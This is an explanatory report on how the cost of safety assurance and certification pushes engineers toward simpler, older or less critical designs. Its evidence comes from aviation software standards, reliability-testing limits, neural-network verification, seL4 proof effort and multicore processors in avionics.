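# How assurance costs shape which AI architectures get built and deployed

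## What is assurance, and how does its cost enter a design decision?

Assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its use, and of getting someone to check that evidence. Makers of aircraft, reactors, cars and medical devices do a great deal of it, because regulators will not let a flight computer or a reactor controller into service just because its maker says it is safe. The work takes money and time. It can also reduce performance, since engineers sometimes leave out a useful feature, or add a check that slows the system down, to make the evidence easier to produce. The assurance cost includes the money, the time and the lost performance.

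That cost depends partly on architecture, the way designers divide a system into parts and connect them. Two designs that do much the same job can need very different amounts of evidence. Designers who know this beforehand will take it into account, so a safety rule can influence what people build even if it contains no design requirements. The same could happen with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, if their developers had to supply comparable evidence before release.

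### Basic terms

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, defines development assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. Adequate confidence is less than proof, and the level required rises with the harm a failure could cause.

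The evidence includes both verification and validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks that they built the right system. Suppose a specification tells a car to brake when an obstacle is 20 metres ahead. Software that always brakes at 20 metres passes verification but fails validation, because the specification is wrong. A car at motorway speed needs much more than 20 metres to stop.

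In certification, a regulator or an authorised body formally accepts the evidence. The National Academies place it in the last of eight steps, which start with hazard analysis and risk assessment and continue through design, testing and monitoring in service. The last step also includes documenting every change to the system, including maintenance. Only some industries and jurisdictions require a formal certificate, so a firm can do assurance without certification.

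A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a well-made safety case contains claims, the arguments that support them, evidence such as test results, the context in which the claims hold, and assumptions. For instance, an argument that engineers have eliminated every identified hazard may rest on the assumption that they identified every credible one. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument for why software that meets DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, should be safe. The standard had left much of that argument unstated, and they found the links between its evidence and its conclusions hard to see.

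An assurance level sets how much evidence a component needs, based on how much harm its failure could cause. Aircraft software has five levels, from A, the most demanding, to E, which has no objectives. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

### From a hazard to a level

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), written for small aeroplanes, shows how a component gets its level. The applicant first lists what each function does for the pilot and what would happen if it stopped or gave false information. The attitude display, for example, shows whether the aeroplane is climbing, diving or banking. A pilot in cloud has no horizon to check it against, and the guidance classes a misleading attitude display as catastrophic. Failure of the slip-skid indicator, which shows whether the aeroplane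 is flying sideways through a turn, counts as minor.

A table then converts severity into a level. For the smallest class, typically single-engined piston aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds, the primary system requires level C if a failure would be catastrophic and level D if it would be minor. For a commuter aeroplane, a catastrophic failure requires level A.

The table also caps how often each failure may happen. The FAA based the cap for the smallest class on accident rates. Single-engined aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. Roughly a tenth of those were traced to the aeroplane's systems, which gives one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed about ten possible catastrophic failures per aeroplane, so each may occur at most once in a million flight hours. The cap for commuter aeroplanes is once in a billion hours.

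The cap on failure rate suits parts that wear out or break. Mistakes in software are there from the start, and no one can run enough tests to find them all in a complex system, so the level sets how rigorous the development process must be.

### A simple model of the choice

The model that follows is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A designer compares architectures and picks the one with the highest net value:

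net value = value − building cost − assurance cost

A complex design is worth 100 and costs 30 to build, while a simple one is worth 80 and costs 20. The assurance cost depends on the level the hazard analysis assigns.

| Design | Assurance level | Value | Building cost | Assurance cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Low | 100 | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| Simple | Low | 80 | 20 | 2 | 58 |
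| Complex | High | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Simple | High | 80 | 20 | 15 | 45 |

The complex design wins by 65 to 58 at the low level, but the simple one wins by 45 to 10 at the high level, although neither design's function or build cost has changed.

Before assurance costs, the complex design leads the simple one by 10 (70 against 60), so it stays ahead until its assurance costs 10 more than the simple design's. Assurance changes the choice of architecture only when it costs more for one design than for another. If it cost 50 for either design, the complex one would still lead, by 20 to 10. If it cost 75 for either, neither would be worth building.

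Published estimates suggest that the rise in the example is plausible. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) reports expert estimates that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double development cost, and mentions earlier work that put certification overhead at 25 to 100%. In the table, the combined cost of building and assurance rises about 2.6 times for the complex design and 1.6 times for the simple one. The model's result depends on this gap between the two designs, but neither published estimate separates complex designs from simple ones.

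*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-verification tool, estimates that full certification of a complex avionics system at level A, the top of the scale, costs more than $25 million and takes five or more years. Engineers at that level produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at a cost of about $100 a line. The per-line figure covers all of their work, so it overstates what assurance alone adds. The survey also presents the tool as a way to cut such costs.

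Some design software already does the model's calculation. Under IEC 61508, when one piece of software carries out functions with different safety levels, engineers must develop all of it to the highest level unless they can show that the parts are independent. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki apply this rule to each processor core, so an engineer who saves a core by putting a minor function on the same core as a critical one must develop both to the critical standard. Their tool includes this extra development cost as it searches over hardware, layout and safety mechanisms together. They also tested rules that fix the safety mechanism first and then work out the layout. On nine benchmark problems, under their more conservative prices, each of these rules at least once failed to find a workable design or found a more expensive one than the joint search did. The prices are illustrative, so the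 result shows that designers can calculate the trade-off, but not how often firms do so.

Cars have a similar constraint. According to *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026), integrity levels restrict which functions may share a processor and how engineers must separate those functions' memory.

### One-time cost, re-assurance and delay

A single figure for assurance cost hides three different things, and they weigh on designs differently.

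The one-time cost covers writing the documents, qualifying the tools and learning the procedure, all of which a firm must do before anyone will examine its product. *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, looked at security evaluations of commercial software and hardware for government use. Laboratories told the auditors that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documentation before testing could start. Later evaluations could be faster and cheaper for vendors who kept their documents up to date. Firms that can spread the one-time cost over many products or customers have an advantage over competitors that can't.

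Re-assurance is the work a firm must repeat after changing the system. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) breaks the certification cost of automotive chips into six terms: failure analysis, verification, tool qualification, fault injection, audit, and re-certification after over-the-air updates. The re-certification cost recurs for as long as the maker keeps updating the product.

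Assurance costs can be large. Aviation Today (2017) reported a US homeland-security official as saying that changing one line of code in a piece of avionics equipment costs $1 million and takes a year. This is one official's round number, from a speech about how hard it is to patch aircraft against hackers, so it should not be read as an average. On a smaller scale, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the added work in a project where a team followed DO-178C in short repeated cycles. About 70% of participants said they had to redo verification work in every cycle, whereas the older method had a single verification phase, but the repetition did catch defects earlier.

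Architecture particularly affects re-assurance. When a vendor in the GAO study released a new version, it could request a fresh evaluation of the whole product or a check of the changes alone. The auditors also noted that if a product's security functions are in a few modules, only those modules may need examination. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) says of computer chips that "verification cost is partly an architectural choice", because stable interfaces and explicit protocols keep the evidence about one part from depending on the rest. It also warns that the extra boundaries can increase chip area or power use, or reduce speed, and that the savings may come only over many revisions.

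Delay is the value lost while a finished product waits. A sales engineering director at Cisco, quoted in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), complained that approval in the same security programme commonly took 10 to 18 months when it should have taken no more than six, and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. A vendor has an obvious interest in quicker approval, but buyers had noticed the problem too. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told the GAO that the approved list did not carry the most current versions.

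Splitting the cost can change the model's result. Suppose the complex design's cost of 60 consists of 30 in one-time work, 10 in delay, and five planned updates at 4 each, while the simple design's 15 consists of 8, 2, and five updates at 1 each. With ten updates, the complex design's net value falls from 10 to −10, while the simple design's falls only from 45 to 40. With no updates, the net values are 30 for the complex design and 50 for the simple one. A developer who expects to make frequent updates therefore has more reason to care about architecture than one who ships a product once.

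### Five responses open to a designer

When assurance is expensive, a designer can simplify the design, confine the difficult part, give it a less critical job, keep an old approved design, or not deploy.

The design change in the table is simplification, which can directly reduce the analysis that aviation guidance requires. For a failure classed as major, the FAA accepts a qualitative assessment of a simple system, but it also requires a numerical analysis if the system is complex and lacks redundancy.

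Confining the difficult part means keeping it but making a simpler part responsible for most of the safety. The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, has a formal procedure for this. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets an architect split a level D requirement into a level C requirement on one element and a level A requirement on another. The architect can also assign the whole requirement to one element and use ordinary quality management for the other. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) recommends the procedure when a complex element cannot meet a high level, would cost too much to bring to that level, or was not developed to the standard. Confinement also has costs. In Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's scheme, a checker that shares a core with the component it monitors does not protect against random hardware faults, so the designer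 may have to buy a second core.

Giving a component a less critical job lowers the assurance level it needs, even if the component itself stays the same. In the FAA table, a system on a commuter aeroplane needs level A if it is the primary source of a critical function, but only level B if it is the secondary source. This is an obvious route for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and is hard to check against a written specification. The same software can advise a person instead of acting alone.

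Keeping an old approved design saves money because much of the evidence for it already exists, while the evidence for a better design with no such history has to be produced from scratch. The FAA calls a system conventional if its function, technology and use closely match those of approved systems in common service. For a major failure, an applicant can often just show that the new installation resembles an earlier one.

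In the model, not deploying is the right choice whenever every net value is negative. That choice can still leave people less safe, because the product may itself be a safety device. The FAA (1999) wrote that terrain warnings and weather displays might dramatically reduce some kinds of accident in small aeroplanes, but that they were prohibitively expensive and certification added to the cost. It therefore sorted small aeroplanes into four classes and set less demanding requirements for the lighter ones. By 2011 a large number of electronic displays had been installed in small aeroplanes, and the FAA judged that they "would have been too costly" on the lightest classes without the change. It also cited a study of a demonstration programme in Alaska that attributed lower accident rates to the four-class system. However, the FAA was assessing its own reform, and equipment prices may also have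 fallen over those years.

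## Why do complex and learned components cost more to assure?

The FAA allows a system on a commuter aeroplane at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't confirm that a system meets this limit because they would take far too long. Engineers therefore need other kinds of evidence, which are cheap to produce for a simple component, expensive for a complex one and sometimes unavailable for a learned one.

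### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a component fails at random at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a component with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it. That means e^(−pT) = 0.05, so pT is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3:

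T ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate is below p per hour, engineers must test it for about 3/p hours without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need 4.6/p hours. At 95% confidence, showing a rate below one failure in a thousand hours takes 3,000 hours, or about four months on one machine. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. If the component fails once during the test, the 95% figure rises to about 4.7/p, and if engineers then fix the fault, they have a new product with no test record.

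Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one unit would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 units together would take 114 years. They noted that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten units.

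They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to track how fast the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

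The other shortcut, running tests faster than real time, works for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have little idle time to skip. Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They point out that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the method of checking answers are correct.

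The result does not depend much on the choice of statistical method. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior view, a failure-free run of any length gives only an even chance that the next run of that length will also be failure-free. That observer would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failing. Less testing is enough only if the observer has good reason to be confident in the system beforehand.

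Cars have a less extreme target, because human drivers fail more often than aircraft systems are allowed to. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is below the human one. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one can be enough to show that the injury rate is below the human one.

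Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo drove those miles after putting the cars into service. It relies on a safety case to decide whether the cars are ready and describes the miles as a retrospective check. The miles do provide evidence about more common events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

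One objection to the RAND calculation is that it assumes nothing is known about a car except its mileage. A December 2025 post in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that no one would develop an autonomous vehicle without many precautions, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already support. This is reasonable, but it means that most of the confidence must come from evidence gathered before the driving, and the cost of that evidence depends heavily on the design.

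### Where else confidence can come from

With many physical structures, one test covers a range of cases. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software lacks this continuity. A program can work for two inputs and fail for one in between, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than excessive stress. A tester can sometimes try every input of a very small program, but a program that takes two 32-bit numbers already has about 18 billion billion possible inputs.

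Engineers can also argue from a development method's track record, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the method has succeeded in all n past uses and nothing was known about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Using two or three separately written versions and voting on their outputs helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

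Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers gain confidence in a design by changing as little as possible from a trusted one and preferring the simple option at each decision. A reviewer can read a short program and follow every path through it. With more interacting parts, the reviewer has more combinations to consider, and a mistake in one part can undermine the evidence about another. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler of NASA similarly consider mathematical proof and reliability analysis tractable only for systems designed with those methods in mind and with few interacting components.

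### What DO-178C requires instead

DO-178C relies on a disciplined development process instead of a measured failure rate. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements, and write source code from those. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is suspect because it may do something unintended.

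Developers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. The measure gets stricter with the assurance level. Take a warning that should sound when an aeroplane is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up:

- At level C, the tests must execute every statement. One test, with the aeroplane low and the gear up, runs the line that sounds the warning.
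- At level B, each decision must also come out both ways, so the developer adds a test in which the warning stays silent.
- At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: low with gear up, high with gear up, and low with gear down.

The level A rule, "modified condition/decision coverage", requires at least 11 tests for a decision with ten conditions, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. If the full set of requirements-based tests leaves some code unexercised, either a requirement or test is missing or the code has an unintended function.

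Much of the extra cost of complexity in ordinary software arises because every added requirement needs a trace, a review and tests, and every added condition needs at least one more test. The standard has 71 objectives at level A, 43 of which concern verification, and about 25 at level D.

It is unclear whether the method achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence of how well such practices work. They argued that efforts to avoid and remove bugs are evidence that a program may have none. This is not evidence of a particular failure rate, but it is useful because a program without bugs never causes a failure itself.

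### Why this evidence fails for a neural network

A neural network's code is short. It multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer by layer. The network's behaviour comes almost entirely from the weights, which a training algorithm adjusted until the outputs fit the training data.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines how the DO-178C objectives apply to a neural network. Traceability fails because no engineer chose any particular weight to meet a requirement, and in practice nobody can say which function a given weight serves. A developer can meet the coverage objective and still learn almost nothing about the network, because the code has almost no branches and nearly every input runs all of it. The paper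 cites an experiment in which a single random test input achieved 100% coverage.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the same problem. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, lists traceability and coverage among the main obstacles to certifying learned components.

DO-178C lets developers treat tables and databases that adjust a program's behaviour as configuration files. A developer who treated a neural network's weights this way would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that practical for a small set of parameters and impossible for a large network.

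They did find a way to meet the standard at level D, which covers functions whose failure would be minor. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at that level. The developer writes ordinary high-level requirements for what the network should do and tests it against those. From level C upwards, the standard does have objectives for low-level requirements, so this approach no longer avoids the difficulty.

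Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed substitute evidence called "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant would document where the training data came from and show that the data suit the conditions in which the system will operate. The applicant would also put numerical bounds on how well the network performs on new inputs, and show that moving it from the training computers to the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. The conventional software around the network still needs conventional evidence, so most of this work is additional.

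The more fundamental problem is that a learned component never has a complete specification. The National Academies observe that data specify what the component should do, and no one can collect data for every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between the examples, which is hard to justify for some learning algorithms.

This also means developers can no longer argue that the program may be free of faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think very high reliability is possible for conventional software because it has a specification to satisfy. They consider it unlikely for learned models, because testers find failures so easily that nobody can believe a perfect model exists. Some error can remain however good the training is, for example when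 two people label the same blurred image differently and the network cannot agree with both.

An assessor who cannot argue that a network is free of faults has to estimate how often it errs, so the testing formula applies again. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 labelled examples with no misses. The examples must also resemble what the detector will meet in service. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with very different patients. Cases that were rare at the first hospital may be common at the second, and the error rate rises.

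Learned components also have to be re-assured after retraining, which adds to the cost. Systems on roads and in hospitals keep encountering things that were not in their training data, and the National Academies conclude that systems in such settings need to be retrained repeatedly on newly collected examples. Retraining can change every weight in the network, and there are no module boundaries to limit which earlier test results it invalidates, so much of the testing has to be repeated.

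### Proving things about a network

Formal verification avoids the testing limit by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range, including inputs no one has tried. Researchers can verify neural networks this way, but the work required grows very quickly with the size of the network.

Many networks consist of neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero when it is negative, so each neuron is either on or off. Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its largest and smallest output. But different inputs switch on different neurons, and a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible on-off patterns, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

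Verification tools use a method called branch and bound to avoid checking the patterns one by one. They first compute a rough bound on the output for all patterns at once, and split the problem into cases only if the bound is too loose. For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1, and add the outputs of two neurons. The first neuron outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so the rough bound is 2, which is too loose. The tool then splits on the sign of x. When x is positive, the second neuron is off and the sum is x. When x is negative, the first is off and the sum is −x. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. In a larger network, each case may need further splits, and in the worst case the number of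 cases doubles with every neuron.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying properties of networks of this kind is NP-complete. Checking one pattern is quick, but a network can encode a hard logic puzzle so that finding a violation means solving the puzzle. No known method is fast on every problem in this class. The result concerns the worst case, so tools may still do well on many practical networks.

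An annual competition tests such tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, each problem consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The networks varied enormously in size:

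| Network in the 2025 competition | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller, checked for stability | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Cut-down vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

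Contestants were given networks of these sizes, but a tool could run out of time on any of them. Parameter counts alone are also a misleading guide to difficulty. The 68-million-parameter image generator has only five inputs to vary, and some problems for the largest classifier change a single pixel. Bensalem and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, with verification methods limited by either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that may change.

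The transformers are the networks most similar to frontier models, which have billions of parameters. The researchers who proposed this problem set cut their transformers to two or three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. These small networks correctly sort about 60% of ordinary test images into ten categories. Training them to resist small disturbances probably accounts for part of that low score. Even so, the example shows how assurance can reduce performance, and customers may not want a network simple enough for a tool to analyse.

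The proven properties are also narrow. For the transformers, a proof shows only that the answer for one image stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. It does not show that the original answer was correct.

Some tools give weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger networks. One 2025 entrant's method scales better but gives only a probability that the property holds. According to the National Academies, verification of most large networks has to rely on testing instead.

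### What high assurance has cost

The best-known measurement of the effort needed for a full proof comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while proving that its 8,700 lines of C code match the specification took about 20. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code.

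About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need about six person-years of proof. By these figures, proof took nine times as much work as design and coding the first time, and would take about three times as much the second time. The team had designed the kernel to be provable, for instance by limiting the points at which one task could interrupt another. They assumed, without proving it, that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

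Firms seldom publish data on certified avionics. One Brazilian company's fly-by-wire project, with flight-control software at level A, ran from 2013 to 2017. It took 1,780 person-months to produce about 170,000 lines of code, or roughly five lines per person per working day. This rate is within the range that the *ESBMC* survey gives for level A. Staffing peaked at 55 people during verification, compared with 45 during coding.

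The company had used COCOMO II, a standard cost model, to estimate that the work would take 1,257 person-months of effort over 31 months. It took 42% more effort and 54 months. Some of the extra effort came from the software itself, which the company had expected to be 140,000 lines long. But the model had no adjustment for the activities that DO-178C requires, such as reviews by people other than the developers. With the settings the company chose, doubling a program's size also multiplies the model's effort estimate by about 2.2, so the estimated effort per line is higher for larger programs.

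Neither project shows how much assurance alone adds. The avionics figure includes design and coding, and no one built the same flight controls without certification for comparison. The seL4 figure separates proof from programming, but it comes from a research team doing the work for the first time.

### What happens if AI writes the proofs

Writing proofs is a promising task for AI because a wrong attempt does little harm. A proof assistant, the kind of program the seL4 team used, checks every step mechanically and rejects any proof with a gap, so reviewers do not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

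Language models were already good at some of this work in 2025. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that success on one set of proof tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The tasks were much smaller than an operating-system kernel, so the success rate can't be converted directly into a saving on something like seL4. Still, most of seL4's cost was the labour of writing proofs, which AI can replace. The saving could recur with every update, because the proof has to change when the program does.

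Someone still has to write and validate the specification. The car that always brakes at 20 metres could have a flawless machine-checked proof and still crash. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may not match the world.

Learned components usually lack a precise specification to verify them against. The National Academies ask, for example, how anyone would specify in terms of pixels that an image contains a car. Even an AI that writes excellent proofs needs a statement to prove. It could prove that the code running the network multiplies matrices correctly, but most of the mistakes that matter are in the weights.

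Some learned components do have usable specifications. Engineers can state that a controller must keep a drone stable, or that a part's estimated remaining life must not rise as its condition worsens. Better automated proof should make these components cheaper to assure, particularly when the network is small. Its effect on large networks is harder to predict. AI might find better verification algorithms, but the NP-completeness result rules out an algorithm that is efficient in every case unless P = NP.

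Cheaper proofs could therefore make learned components more expensive relative to conventional ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional component costs 40 to assure, with 30 going to proof and 10 to specification and review. A learned component for the same job costs 60, nearly all of it for data collection and testing. If AI cuts the cost of proof by 90%, the conventional component's assurance cost falls to 13, while the learned component's barely changes. The gap grows from 20 to about 47. A designer would then choose the learned component only if, before assurance costs, it were worth at least about 47 more than the conventional one, up from 20.

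## Have certification costs led engineers to choose simpler or older designs?

Engineers in regulated industries sometimes turn down better technology that they could easily buy, as we would expect if complex designs cost more to assure. Avionics firms buy chips with several processors and switch off all but one. Many American reactors still use analog safety controls, and Boeing was still modifying the 737 half a century after the FAA first certified it. These cases show how assurance costs affect ordinary engineering, since none involves a learned component. Each case could have other explanations, and the effects on safety varied.

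### Multicore processors in aircraft

A multicore processor has several cores, each able to run its own program. The cores usually share memory and the wiring that leads to it, so if two of them request data at the same moment, one has to wait, even if their programs never exchange data. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), the European guidance on certifying these chips, calls such effects interference.

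Delays from cores competing for memory hardly matter on a laptop, but a flight-control program must finish by a fixed deadline, and its developer has to show that it will do so even in the worst case. As an invented example, suppose a task takes 6 milliseconds when no other core is competing, with 4 spent on calculation and 2 on fetching data. On a four-core chip, each fetch might have to wait for one fetch from each of the other three cores. Fetching could then take 8 milliseconds and the whole task 12. The engineer must therefore reserve 12 milliseconds, even if the task nearly always takes about 6.

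If every task needs twice the time, four cores can guarantee only as much work as two undisturbed ones. If interference multiplies worst-case times by f, m cores can guarantee only as much work as m/f undisturbed ones. For tasks that only fetch data, f could reach 4 on this chip, and the three extra cores would add nothing. Researchers at the University of North Carolina call this the "one-out-of-m" problem. In 2017, Kim, Ward and colleagues wrote in *Attacking the One-Out-Of-m Multicore Problem…* that disabling all but one core was common practice in avionics.

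Assuring a multicore chip adds work as well as reducing its usable capacity. At levels A and B, EASA sets ten objectives for the chip on top of the usual ones for software, such as those in DO-178C. The applicant must find every channel through which programs could interfere with one another, and verify that the chosen remedy works. They must also show that the programs together never demand more than the chip can supply, and that each still finishes on time when all are running. Another objective is to detect and contain failures inside the chip, possibly with a separate safety device. Level C has six objectives, and the interference analysis is optional if the programs do not need strict isolation from one another. None of the ten applies at levels D and E, or to a chip with only one active core.

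Much of this work is hard to do without testing the chip, because the mechanisms that decide which core goes first are proprietary. EASA warns that simulations of them are less likely to reveal errors than tests on the real chip. Design choices can reduce the work. If the applicant shows that the platform keeps each program within its own share of time and memory, EASA allows each program to be verified separately. Otherwise, programs that can still interfere with each other have to be tested together in their final configuration, so after a later change to one, the evidence about the others may need to be reviewed again.

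Switching off the extra cores avoids all ten objectives. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools and services, reports that many avionics developers do this, although they must still prove that the cores are off and will stay off. In *The March To Multicore Processors Continues*, a mid-2026 trade article in Aerospace Innovations, Rapita's multicore engineering lead, Sam Thompson, says that multicore chips are already everywhere in civil and military aircraft, but that most have a single active core because this avoids an "expensive, complex, and time-consuming process". Rapita has some interest in the process being seen as difficult, but the North Carolina researchers had described the same practice nine years earlier.

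Aviation also adopted multicore processors late. IBM introduced the first one in 2001, and airborne use followed about 20 years later, according to Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*. They consider unpredictable timing a key reason for the delay. CMC Electronics, a Canadian firm, began exploring multicore computers in 2012, and Aviation Today (2021) reported that one of its products became the first multicore product certified at level A in March 2021. Even then, CMC ran only its own supporting services across several cores, because it could fully control how those interfered with one another. The operating system's supplier said it had put 80 staff-years into isolating programs on different cores from one another.

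ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval* (2024) describes a cockpit display that uses all of its processor cores. The manufacturer says the display has 75% more capability than traditional single-core processors. This figure is for only one product, but it gives some idea of what a developer may give up by leaving cores idle.

Part of the delay came from uncertainty about what regulators would accept. A team of certification specialists published a first position paper in 2014 and revised it in 2016. EASA's guidance followed in 2022 and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* in 2024. For most of the 20 years, a firm that wanted to use several cores had to work out for itself what evidence would be enough. The current guidance leaves the method to the applicant, and an engineer at the toolmaker TASKING told Aerospace Innovations that some programmes have spent years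 studying interference without reaching a certifiable design.

The delay has other explanations. Sharp and colleagues point out that phones, cars and data centres now drive the chip market, so aerospace firms have little influence over what chipmakers offer. Many avionics functions also run well on one core. These facts could explain why firms were slow to buy multicore chips, but they do less to explain why firms that had bought them left cores switched off. Those firms had already paid for the extra cores and could use them without changing supplier. Some didn't need the capacity. For those that did, the main difference between using one core and using four was the evidence they had to produce.

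The effect is weakening because chipmakers are discontinuing fast single-core processors. Firms can still buy a multicore chip and run only one core, and some keep the idle cores in reserve. One operating-system vendor says customers have later switched cores on by changing the start-up settings and the scheduler, without recompiling their programs. They may still need new evidence, because EASA tells applicants to recheck which objectives apply whenever they activate a core.

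Kim and colleagues in the North Carolina group tried to recover the lost capacity. They started from a proposal by Steve Vestal, then an engineer at Honeywell, to use cautious time estimates for the most critical tasks and more realistic ones for the rest. They then added reserved areas of memory to reduce interference with critical tasks. They tested the method on about three million randomly generated sets of tasks, using timings measured on a four-core chip. In 64% of scenarios, it could schedule at least one core's worth more work than a standard multicore scheduler, and the average gain in those scenarios was 1.8 to 2.8 cores. The standard scheduler did better in 22% of scenarios, especially those with many short tasks. Adding only reserved memory to the standard scheduler gained about a quarter of a core.

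They also ran ten sets of tasks on the chip for ten minutes each, and no task in the two most critical classes missed a deadline. Ten-minute runs and measured timings do not provide the guarantee a certifier wants at level A, so the study mainly shows how much capacity cautious estimates can waste. The US Air Force and Army helped fund the work. UNC's project web page, *A Multicore Real-Time Mixed-Criticality Framework for Avionics*, calls pessimism in timing validation "a key stumbling block" to efficient use of multicore computers in the US armed forces.

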